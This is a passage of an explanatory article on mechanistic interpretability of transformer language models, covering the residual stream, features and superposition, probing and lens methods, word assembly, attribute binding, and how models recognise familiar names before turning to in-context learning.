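# How transformer language models detect features of a prompt and use them to choose words

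## How a transformer turns a prompt into word probabilities

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every item that could come next. Chat systems such as Claude and ChatGPT run on these models. Software picks one item according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Training, not a programmer, determines how the network turns text into probabilities. It repeatedly adjusts the network's numerical weights, billions of them in a large model, so that the words that actually come next in a huge body of text get higher probability.

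Researchers therefore have to work out the rules after the fact, in a field called mechanistic interpretability. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this work to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program. Much of the field's work on language rests on the proposal that a model forms internal representations of what a prompt contains (an animal, a language, a request for an antonym), and that these representations raise or lower the scores of particular words. A prompt as short as "The opposite of small is" is enough to show how this works.

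### From tokens to probabilities

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Common English words usually get one token each, so this prompt becomes five. The model looks up each token in its embedding matrix $W_E$, a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The row is a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, and $d$ runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, according to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At this point the vector for "small" is the one it would have in any other sentence. (Models also need information about word order. Some add it to the embedding and others bring it in later, inside the attention layers.)

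From here on each of the five positions carries its own vector, and every layer of the model reads these vectors, computes something and adds the result back in. Writing $h_i^l$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$,

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $a_i^l$ comes from the layer's attention part and $f_i^l$ from its MLP part. The running sum is the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and layers affect one another only through what they add to it. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The equation leaves out a normalisation step, which rescales the vector before a layer reads it.

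A model with no layers would compute scores for the next token directly from the embedding of the last one. After "The opposite of small is", it could use only the word "is", so at best it would reproduce how often each word follows "is" in general. Statistics about pairs of neighbouring words are enough to predict "Obama" after "Barack", but they cannot favour "large" here because the relevant information is at earlier positions. Attention is the part of the network that moves information between positions.

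An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies the residual stream at every position by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. For position $i$ the head compares its query with the key of every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and turns the results into weights that add up to one:

$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \quad j \le i$$

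Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. The head then averages the values with these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$ and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$. Suppose, for example, that at "is" a head has a weight of 0.6 on "small" and 0.3 on "opposite". It will add to the last position a mixture of what its value matrix extracts from those two words. The weights determine which positions the information comes from, and the value and output matrices determine which part of it is copied and in what form. A head cannot read from later positions, so the vector at "small" can't include information about "is". The model's prediction comes from the last position because the vector there can draw on the entire prompt.

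MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron; some papers write "feed-forward") work within one position. They apply two matrices with a nonlinear function $\sigma$ between them:

$$f = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

where $x$ is the residual stream at that position after attention has added its part, and the $b$ terms are learned constants. Each row of $W_{\text{in}}$ belongs to one neuron. The neuron measures how far $x$ points along its row, and $\sigma$ converts the measurement into an activation. The simplest choice of $\sigma$, called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The matching column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is what the neuron adds to the stream, scaled by its activation. Because of the nonlinearity a neuron can respond to a conjunction. With a suitably negative constant it could stay at zero when the last position holds information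 about "small" alone, or about opposites alone, and become active when both are there. Whether real models arrive at antonyms in this way is a question for experiments.

After the last layer the model normalises the vector at "is" and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row $u_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary. Each token thereby gets a raw score, its logit: $z_t = u_t \cdot \text{norm}(h_{\text{final}})$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

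$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of only three words and assigns logits of 5 to "large", 4 to "big" and 1 to "cold". Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 72%, 27% and 1%. If a layer adds a vector that raises the logit of "big" by one, "big" and "large" tie at just under 50% each, even though the logit of "large" hasn't changed. Adding the same amount to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two words' probabilities. A word can therefore lose probability because another word's logit rose, which matters when attributing a change in the output to one internal cause.

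In a separate step, the software chooses a token from these probabilities. It may take the most probable token every time or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Often it first divides all logits by a number called the temperature. In the three-word example, a temperature of 0.5 would raise the probability of "large" from 72% to 88%. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even. The software then adds the chosen token to the prompt in the sixth position and repeats the process.

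### Three things called a feature

Papers in this field use "feature" in at least three senses and sometimes switch between them. In the loosest sense, a feature is a fact about the text, such as that the prompt is in English, mentions a size, or asks for an antonym. Anyone can check such facts without looking inside the model, and "property of the prompt" is a clearer name for them. In the second sense, a feature is a pattern of activity inside the model that researchers propose represents some property. The pattern is usually a direction in the model's activations, which are the vectors and numbers it computes on the way to its output. In the third sense, a feature is one unit of a sparse dictionary, an auxiliary network that researchers train to break activations into many parts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use the word this way in *Circuit Tracing* and mention that other papers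 call these units "latents".

Rai and colleagues combine two of these senses when they define a feature as "a human-interpretable input property that is encoded in LM activations". They assume that the property and the pattern match, but the two can differ. A prompt can have a property for which the model has no single direction, and a direction may track a property only in some contexts, or track something close to it that nobody has a word for. A dictionary can also split one property over several units. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), who build these tools, write in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

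### Superposition and the linear representation hypothesis

Most neurons in language models seem to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A neuron that becomes active for antonym questions, for example, might also become active for unrelated text. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed an explanation that later work has largely adopted. A network can benefit from representing more features than it has neurons or dimensions, and it can do so by giving the features directions that are almost at right angles to one another. They call this arrangement superposition.

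To see what it costs, take two features with unit-length directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ and strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$. The activation that contains both is $h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2$. Reading off the strength of feature 1 means taking the dot product

$$w_1 \cdot h = x_1 + x_2\,(w_1 \cdot w_2)$$

and the last term is interference. It vanishes if the directions are exactly perpendicular, but a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ such directions. Allow small deviations from a right angle, and the number of directions that fit grows enormously as $d$ grows.

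A two-dimensional example shows why superposition can be useful. Place three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is −0.5. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the two dimensions represent all three features correctly. If features 1 and 2 are both active, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active feature comes out at half its strength. Superposition therefore causes little error when features are sparse, meaning that few are active together. Features of text tend to be sparse because any given text leaves out most things it could mention. The example also shows how polysemantic neurons could arise. If the plane's two coordinates are neurons, at least one of them is nonzero for two or more of the three features, so its activity alone does not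 reveal which feature is present. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in very small networks with artificial data, and many researchers infer that it also occurs in large language models.

This account assumes that features are directions, and that a feature's strength is how far an activation extends along its direction. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. The architecture makes it somewhat plausible, because layers read from the residual stream and add to it through matrix multiplications, which pick up directions easily, but it remains unproven. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all features that a network uses are linear directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The survey lists several possible counterexamples to the strong version, including studies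 that describe days of the week as lying on a circle. The weak version claims so little that it is hard to see what could refute it.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about what "represented as a direction" means. It could mean that pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as "king" and "queen", always differ along a shared direction or small set of directions. It could also mean that a linear readout can measure the concept, or that adding a vector changes the concept in the output. Lee and colleagues review a mathematical argument that connects these three claims, but it covers only the last layer, where the model scores words by a dot product. For the middle layers, each claim needs its own evidence. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, from the same year, concludes that the hypothesis is "not one hypothesis but a family". According to the survey, such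 a claim becomes testable once it specifies a model, a place in that model, a definition of the feature and a set of data. This seems a reasonable standard for individual papers.

### Tools for finding and testing features

A probe is the simplest way to look for a property inside a model. A researcher collects activations at one layer from prompts that ask for an antonym and prompts that do not, then fits a vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the sign of $w \cdot h + b$ predicts which kind of prompt produced the activation $h$. If the probe also works on new prompts, a linear readout can recover the property, or something correlated with it, from that layer. This does not show that the model uses that information. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) raise this limitation in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and add that each probe measures only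 the concept the researcher had in mind.

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features without being given a list of concepts. It takes an activation $h$, computes a long vector of feature activities $c = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b)$, and rebuilds the activation as $\hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, c$ (some versions add another constant here). Training reduces the reconstruction error $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$ plus a penalty on the activities in $c$, so the autoencoder must describe each activation with few active features even though thousands or millions are available. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a candidate feature direction. People label each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active, which requires judgement.

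A transcoder has the same design but learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features stand in for the layer's computation. In the cross-layer transcoder of Ameisen and colleagues, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Lindsey and colleagues used one with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. Both kinds of dictionary only approximate the model, and researchers still disagree about whether the model itself computes with the features they find.

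The logit lens asks which words an intermediate activation would produce if the model stopped there. It skips the remaining layers and applies the final scoring step directly:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$. If the top of the resulting list reads "pancakes, coffee, bread", a researcher might conclude that the activation encodes something like breakfast. The method costs almost nothing and needs no training. It does assume that a concept lies along the same direction in the middle of the model as at the end, and Rai and colleagues report that its readouts can be unreliable in early layers for that reason. They also caution that such readouts are correlational. A variant called the tuned lens trains a correction for each layer, so that the readout comes closer to the model's eventual output.

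Interventions provide the causal evidence that readouts lack. A researcher changes an activation while the model is running and observes how the output changes. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero, its average over many prompts, or its value from another prompt. Zeros and averages can produce an activation unlike any that occurs in normal use, and the output may change only for that reason. For example, if the component's normal activations are spread evenly around a circle, their average is the centre, which the component never produces.

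Patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, the clean prompt might be "The opposite of small is" and the corrupted prompt "The opposite of hot is". Copying a component's clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that component is enough to at least partly restore the answer "large". Copying its corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean answer depends on that component. Rai and colleagues recommend measuring the effect on the logit of "large" minus the logit of "cold", because components that raise both logits equally don't change the difference.

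Steering adds a chosen direction $v$ to the residual stream, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, because it assumes that one vector can represent a concept across prompts. A swap exchanges one concept for another. Gurnee and colleagues make the two concept directions the columns of a matrix $V$, compute the activation's two coordinates $c = V^{\dagger} h$ (where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$), exchange them, and write the result back as $h + V(c_{\text{swapped}} - c)$. This leaves the part of the activation perpendicular to both directions unchanged. With dictionary features, researchers can make a rougher swap by suppressing one group of features and activating another.

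### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a newer readout from Gurnee and colleagues that aims to describe an activation by what it tends to make the model output, immediately or later. A very small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final residual stream at that position and at later positions $t'$. For small changes, the shift is approximately linear in the change, and the Jacobian, a $d \times d$ matrix of derivatives, describes this relation. Each entry is the rate at which one coordinate of the final vector changes with one coordinate of the earlier vector.

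On a single prompt this matrix mixes a general tendency with the particular use that the prompt makes of the activation. To isolate the general part, the method averages:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

The average runs over starting positions, over the same and all later positions, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, which resemble ordinary training text. (For Claude Sonnet 4.5, another Anthropic model, the default version takes the derivative of the residual stream one layer before the end.) There is then a single matrix for each layer, which the researcher computes once and applies to any activation:

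$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the J-lens becomes the logit lens. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes the relation this way and notes that the two lenses coincide at the last layer, where no correction is needed. At earlier layers they differ in two ways. The J-lens translates between the directions used at layer $\ell$ and those used at the last layer, whereas the logit lens treats them as the same. The J-lens average also includes later positions, so a word can rank high without being a likely next token. At "small" in the example prompt, a J-lens list could in principle contain "large" two tokens before the answer is due.

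Under this scheme, each token has its own direction, $v_t = J_\ell^{\top} u_t$, where $u_t$ is the token's row of the unembedding matrix. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that a small push along $v_t$ raises the token's score fastest, on average over contexts, provided that $u_t$ already includes the linear part of the final normalisation. These J-lens vectors can serve as probes or as directions for steering and swapping. Because each vector corresponds to a single token, a concept with no single-token name shows up in fragments, if at all. A list of words also does not show how the concepts relate to one another.

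A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so combinations of J-lens vectors can typically produce any activation whatever, and saying that an activation is "made of" them would be empty. The J-space is narrower. It contains only the points that a few J-lens vectors can form with nonnegative weights:

$$\sum_{t \in S} c_t v_t, \qquad c_t \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k$$

Here $S$ is a set of at most $k$ tokens. Gurnee and colleagues usually keep $k$ at 25 or below and call the exact limit somewhat arbitrary. The J-space is a large collection of cones, one for each choice of $k$ tokens, rather than a flat subspace. Each activation splits into a J-space component, which is the nearest point on any of those cones, and a remainder. A search algorithm finds this component approximately. Researchers can then change the part of an activation that a few words can describe and leave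 the rest alone, or do the reverse.

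## How objects, topics and names are detected

A transformer detects features of a prompt by matching patterns. At each position, a layer compares the current vector with directions learned in training and responds more strongly when the match is closer. This is seen most clearly in the MLP layers, but they can only match what is already in the vector. Much of detection therefore involves first moving the right information to the right position.

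### MLP keys as pattern detectors

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote an MLP layer as

$$\text{FF}(x) = f(x \cdot K^{\top}) \cdot V$$

This is the MLP formula from the previous section without the constants. A neuron's "key" is its input weights, a row $k_i$ of $K$, and its "value" is its output weights, the matching row $v_i$ of $V$. The neuron's activation, $f(x \cdot k_i)$, is the key's coefficient. The key determines when the neuron responds, and the value determines the effect of that response, such as which words it makes more likely.

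To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 keys in each layer, and sampled ten keys per layer. They ran the model on every sentence of its training data, stopping after each token, and for each key kept the 25 sentence beginnings that gave it the highest coefficients. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25. The students classed repeated phrases and the like as shallow patterns, and recurring topics as semantic ones. They found at least one pattern for each of the 160 keys, with an average of 3.6 per key. The patterns covered 65% to 80% of the sentence beginnings.

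Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9. One key in layer 1 responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", whatever the text was about. A key in layer 6 combined a shallow pattern with a semantic one, as its examples ended in "base" or "bases" and concerned the military. From layer 10 upwards semantic patterns became more common, such as a key for ranges of time and another for television programmes, whose examples had no wording in common. Consistent with this shift, deleting the last word of an example affected a key's response more than deleting the first, but deleting the last word had less effect in the upper layers.

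These labels describe only the inputs that activate each key most strongly. Suppose that a key points equally along two perpendicular directions, one for military subjects and one for sentences ending in "base". A sentence with both properties gets twice the coefficient of a sentence with one, so the top 25 examples would all be about military bases. A baseball report that ends in "base" would still get half that coefficient, but an annotator who saw only the top examples wouldn't know. Features of sparse dictionaries have the same problem, because researchers also label them from top examples. In addition, only one annotator labeled each key. The average of 3.6 patterns per key fits the later view that most neurons are polysemantic.

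### From word pieces to words and names

Tokenizers often split words into pieces, and a key for a word can't match until those pieces have been combined. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) describes an early finding of neurons that respond to "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian". The vector at "arian" starts out the same whatever precedes it, so these neurons depend on information that attention has brought from "Libert". Researchers call this process of combining tokens into words detokenization.

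In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, assembles tokens into words. They compared 10,000 English words of two to four tokens with nonsense words made by shuffling the same tokens, keeping word endings at the end. At the last token of each word, they used a simple classifier that assigns a vector to the group of its nearest neighbours. It could barely separate the real words from the nonsense words in the first layers, but its accuracy rose between layers 2 and 6 and peaked at 89% in layer 13. At the second-to-last token of longer words, it reached only 61%, so its accuracy seems to depend on the word being complete and not merely on tokens that often occur together.

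In another test, Kaplan and colleagues took the vector at a word's last token and put it into a new prompt in place of a single word, with an instruction to repeat that word twice. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the original word in full in 64% of cases, though it had never received such a vector as input. It could not reproduce about 23% of the words from any layer's vector. Either the model does not gather those words into one vector, or this method can't read the result. Misspelled words are harder, but for about 40% of them, the vector at the last token became closest to the embedding of the correct spelling.

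Busigin and Pinter (2026) showed in *Inside the LLM Word Factory* that attention and the MLP do different parts of this work. They studied pairs of artificially split words, such as "poor" cut into "po" and "or", and "error" cut into "err" and "or". Near the end of Llama 2 7B, the vector at "or" closely resembles the intact word's vector for "poor" (cosine similarity 0.91) but not for "error" (0.48). Both words end in the same piece, so the difference must come from the first piece, through attention. Across 6,409 pairs in which one word succeeded in this way and the other failed, they copied the attention output of the model's second layer from the successful word into the failed one. This alone moved the result 53% of the way towards the successful word.

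They then reversed the design, using pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food". Copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap, while copying the MLP output of the same layer closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in information about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with information about the current piece. Ordinary phrases depend far less on this transfer. In pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", where no word has to be assembled from pieces, copying the same attention output closed only about 6% of the gap.

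Whether a model can assemble a word from its pieces can depend on how the word is split. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted words like "technology", much as it does after the intact word. When they split it into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

Researchers disagree about whether the MLP looks up finished words. Kaplan and colleagues describe a "soft" internal lexicon in the MLP layers, which combines several stored vectors for each word. Busigin and Pinter reject the idea of discrete lookup, because multiplying the MLP's output by factors between 0 and 1 improved the assembled word smoothly. This test seems too weak to support their conclusion, because it changes the output after the MLP has computed it, and half of a looked-up vector would probably also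 give about half the improvement. The two accounts may be similar anyway, since the layer Geva and colleagues describe adds up hundreds of values with graded coefficients instead of picking out a single entry.

Busigin and Pinter found this division of labour between attention and MLP in twelve models from eight families, but the number of layers varied. Models that handle word order inside attention, with a method called rotary encoding, needed one to five layers, while models that add learned position vectors to the embeddings needed five to ten. Names of several words seem to be processed similarly. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Do I Know This Entity?* that early attention heads in Google's Gemma 2 models merge a name into its last token, and that later heads fetch facts about the person or film from there.

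### Context, topics and ambiguous words

A complete word can still have several meanings. In "She rowed to the bank", attention heads can add information about rowing to the vector at "bank", and a key in a later MLP layer can then match the riverbank meaning. In "The bank was muddy", heads cannot add information about mud at "bank" because they cannot attend to later words, so any correction has to happen at "muddy" or later.

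Context can also activate a feature for something the prompt never names. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a description of a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant and had abdominal pain, a headache, high blood pressure and mildly abnormal liver values, and asked which other symptom to check for. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active although the prompt did not contain the word. Features for pregnancy contributed most to this activation, followed by features for blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely answer changed from visual disturbances to decreased appetite, a symptom of gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which the model had also represented.

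In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tracked how topics form word by word. They gave a model lists of 80 words and applied the J-lens at every comma. After the single word "shark", the readout already contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the words in a list had nothing in common, only about six of those read so far appeared at any comma. When they all belonged to one category, nearly the whole list appeared within the first few items, including words the model had not yet reached. Memory of the list cannot explain those unread words, so the model more likely represented the shared category. The J-lens can only name single tokens, so it would show the category as many of its members. When a list switched from animals to colours, most of the animals disappeared from the readout after one colour word.

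The same researchers also tested how a model settles on one reading when the input itself is ambiguous. They took sixteen pairs of country names and forty sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", and ended each sentence with a blend of two embeddings:

$$e_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the model receives country B, at $\alpha = 1$ country A, and in between something that no tokenizer produces. For each layer they measured how far the resulting vector $h(\alpha)$ lay along the line from the pure-B vector to the pure-A vector, which can be written as

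$$s(\alpha) = \frac{(h(\alpha) - h(0)) \cdot (h(1) - h(0))}{\|h(1) - h(0)\|^2}$$

In the early layers, $s$ rose smoothly with $\alpha$, so a blend with 30% of country A gave a vector roughly 30% of the way towards country A's vector. From about layer 38, roughly a third of the way through the network, $s$ stayed near 0 or near 1 and switched sharply from one to the other at some threshold. Even for the most even blends, the vectors in the middle and late layers mostly favoured one country, and which one depended on the sentence.

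J-lens readouts also begin to make sense at layer 38, where Gurnee and colleagues place the start of what they call the model's workspace. Since $s$ does not use the J-lens, this match is some evidence that the boundary isn't an artefact of that tool. Gurnee and colleagues compare the switch to "ignition", the sudden commitment to one interpretation that global workspace theory predicts in the brain. A simpler explanation might be that nonlinear layers trained on clean words pull any odd input towards the nearest familiar one. The experiment also used blended inputs instead of real words with two meanings, so it shows a model committing to one reading but not how context picks the right reading of a word like "bank".

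### Tying attributes to the right object

When a prompt contains several objects and attributes, a model must not only detect them but also connect each object with its attributes, which researchers call binding. For example, to answer "Who loves pie?" after "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", the model has to connect Ann with pie. Earlier studies found that models gather information about each group of words at the group's last word. Most concluded that models later find the answer by position. In this example, the model would use "pie" to identify the second clause, then use that clause's position to retrieve "Ann".

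Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested this view against two alternatives in *Mixing Mechanisms*. In one of their examples, the original prompt states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. A second prompt states that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. They copied the residual stream at the last token of the second prompt into the run on the original prompt, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer. Each proposed mechanism predicts a different result.

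| Mechanism | What the copied vector specifies | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second clause | jam |
| Lexical | The clause that contains Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" itself, through a pointer to it | pie |

With twenty clauses, position largely determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. When it pointed to the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of a small Gemma 2 model's answers, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms accounted for much of the rest. Many of the other answers came from clauses near the position that the copied vector specified, which suggests that the positional signal was only approximate there.

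Word order determines which of these two matters more. For "What does Tim love?" the model can use the lexical route, because the vector at "tea" can contain information about Tim. This route fails for "Who loves tea?" because "Tim" comes before "tea", so the vector at "Tim" cannot contain anything about tea. The model has to use a pointer to "Tim" that it worked out earlier. To check that this was a pointer and not the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the copying with an answer, "cod", that did not occur in the original prompt. The vector copied at the layer before retrieval did not produce "cod", as expected of a pointer with nothing to point to, but the vector copied one layer later did.

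They then described the score of each clause $i$ as the sum of the three influences:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to, and the $w$ terms are weights fitted to the data. The positional part is a bell curve $\mathcal{N}$ whose width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list, while the other two parts each raise the score of exactly one clause. This formula scored 0.95 for similarity to the small model's averaged answers, where 1 means identical distributions. A strict positional account scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for treating all clauses as equally likely, because it assigns all the probability to one clause and is often slightly off.

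Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, but they tested only two of them on all ten binding tasks. The prompts were also much more regular than ordinary writing. When they put long filler text between the clauses, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise. They suggest this may partly explain why models tend to overlook information in the middle of long prompts.

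### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A name can be complete and correctly bound while the model has no facts to go with it. Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that separate such names from familiar ones. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got everything wrong. Names in between were left aside. For every feature of a sparse autoencoder they then computed

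$$s^{\text{known}} = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}}$$

where each $f$ is the share of names in that group at whose last token the feature is active. A feature that is active on every known name and on no unknown one scores 1. To find general features, they ranked each one by its worst score across the four types of name.

The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four types. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and on the film "12 Angry Men". Another was active on the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The altered names differ only slightly from the real ones, so these features probably track something closer to recognition than to spelling or subject.

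Ferrando and colleagues also changed these features in the chat version of the smallest model, using 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline to answer nearly every time. Strengthening the known-name feature made it decline slightly less often, and in one example it invented facts about a player who does not exist. The interventions were strong, adding vectors about twice as long as the residual stream vector, and had weaker effects in larger models. The effects plausibly work through later attention heads that fetch facts about a name. These heads normally attend more to known names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced that attention even for known names, so less information about them reached the end of the prompt.

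Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently declines to answer by default. Features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features. Features for unfamiliar names also activate this group, and they seem to switch on by default whenever a name appears. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no record of him. It answered "Basketball" for Michael Jordan because features for known entities and known answers suppressed the features for unfamiliar names and for declining.

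Interventions support much of this account. When the researchers activated the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan. Most of the effects also required changes much larger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

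The same mechanism may explain some invented answers. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. When asked about Josh Batson, a less prominent researcher, it answered that it could not name a paper. Several known-answer features were weakly active for Karpathy and none were for Batson. Suppressing these features in the Karpathy prompt eventually made the model decline there too. Despite their label, known-answer features also activate when the name is familiar but the model cannot recall a paper by that person. They then remove the default refusal, and the model produces a plausible guess.

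### Why models learn features that don't help right away

Many of the features in these examples do little for the next word. At "pie" in "Ann loves pie", a record that the pie goes with Ann hardly helps to predict the full stop. Training nevertheless scores a model only on its next-token predictions. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, give an explanation based on the gradient, the quantity from which training works out how to change each weight. For any position and layer, they split it into three parts:

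$$\nabla_\theta L = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{direct}} + \nabla_\theta L_{\text{pre-cached}} + \nabla_\theta L_{\text{shared}}$$

Here $L$ is the total prediction error over the text and $\theta$ is the set of model weights. Direct learning covers features that improve the prediction of the next token. Pre-caching arises because later positions can attend to the current one. For example, if a record of Ann at "pie" reduces the error when the model later answers "Who loves pie?", training strengthens that record. Circuit sharing arises because the model uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position tends to appear at others, even where the model never uses it.

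Rofin and colleagues tested the roles of pre-caching and circuit sharing by disabling them. To stop pre-caching, they blocked the training signal that runs from errors at later positions back to earlier ones. To stop circuit sharing, they gave the first and second halves of each text separate weights. In one task, the first half was a random sequence of tokens and the second half repeated whichever token had been most frequent. Tracking the most frequent token doesn't help a model predict the random first half. Small models with both mechanisms disabled represented that token poorly during the first half, and restoring either mechanism made it easier to decode. Without pre-caching, models could not learn a harder task that needed two attention layers working in sequence.

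The board game Othello is a more complex case. Researchers have trained transformers only on lists of moves and then recovered the state of the board from their activations. Some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next, so an ideal predictor could ignore them. Rofin and colleagues found that the model represents these squares less accurately than the others but still better than chance. They repeated the training run and added up the effect of each part of the gradient. For the irrelevant squares, they found no clear direct contribution, while pre-caching and circuit sharing both had positive effects. This would explain why earlier studies disagreed about how accurately such a model represents the board.

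In small models trained on children's stories, blocking pre-caching raised the average prediction error from 2.53 to 3.29, so the correct next token typically got less than half its previous probability. Features for parts of speech and grammatical relations hardly weakened, so the models seem to learn simple syntax because it helps predict the very next token. Pre-caching did contribute to a feature that tracks how far into the story a passage is.

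Retraining a large model in this way takes too much compute, so for Gemma 2 2B the researchers instead removed one dictionary feature at a time. They then measured the ratio of the change in predictions further ahead to the change in the very next prediction. Features with extremely high or low ratios were more likely than average to be features for code and other formal text. The high ratios are easier to understand than the low ones, because code contains many things a model has reason to store for later, such as an open bracket. The ratio describes only how the finished model uses a feature, which could have developed for a different reason early in training.

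## How the model recognises which task it has been given

A model has to detect which task a prompt sets, as well as what the prompt mentions. After "hot → cold, big → small, up →", the best next word is "down", although the prompt never mentions opposites. Researchers call it in-context learning when a model follows a pattern in the prompt without any change to its weights. A prompt with examples is few-shot, and one with only the final question, such as "up →", is zero-shot.

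A model could do this in at least two ways. It could compare "up" with the examples "hot" and "big" when it produces the answer. Or it could first condense the examples into an internal state that stands for "give the opposite", then apply that state to "up". In 2023 two groups independently found evidence for such a state.

### Function vectors

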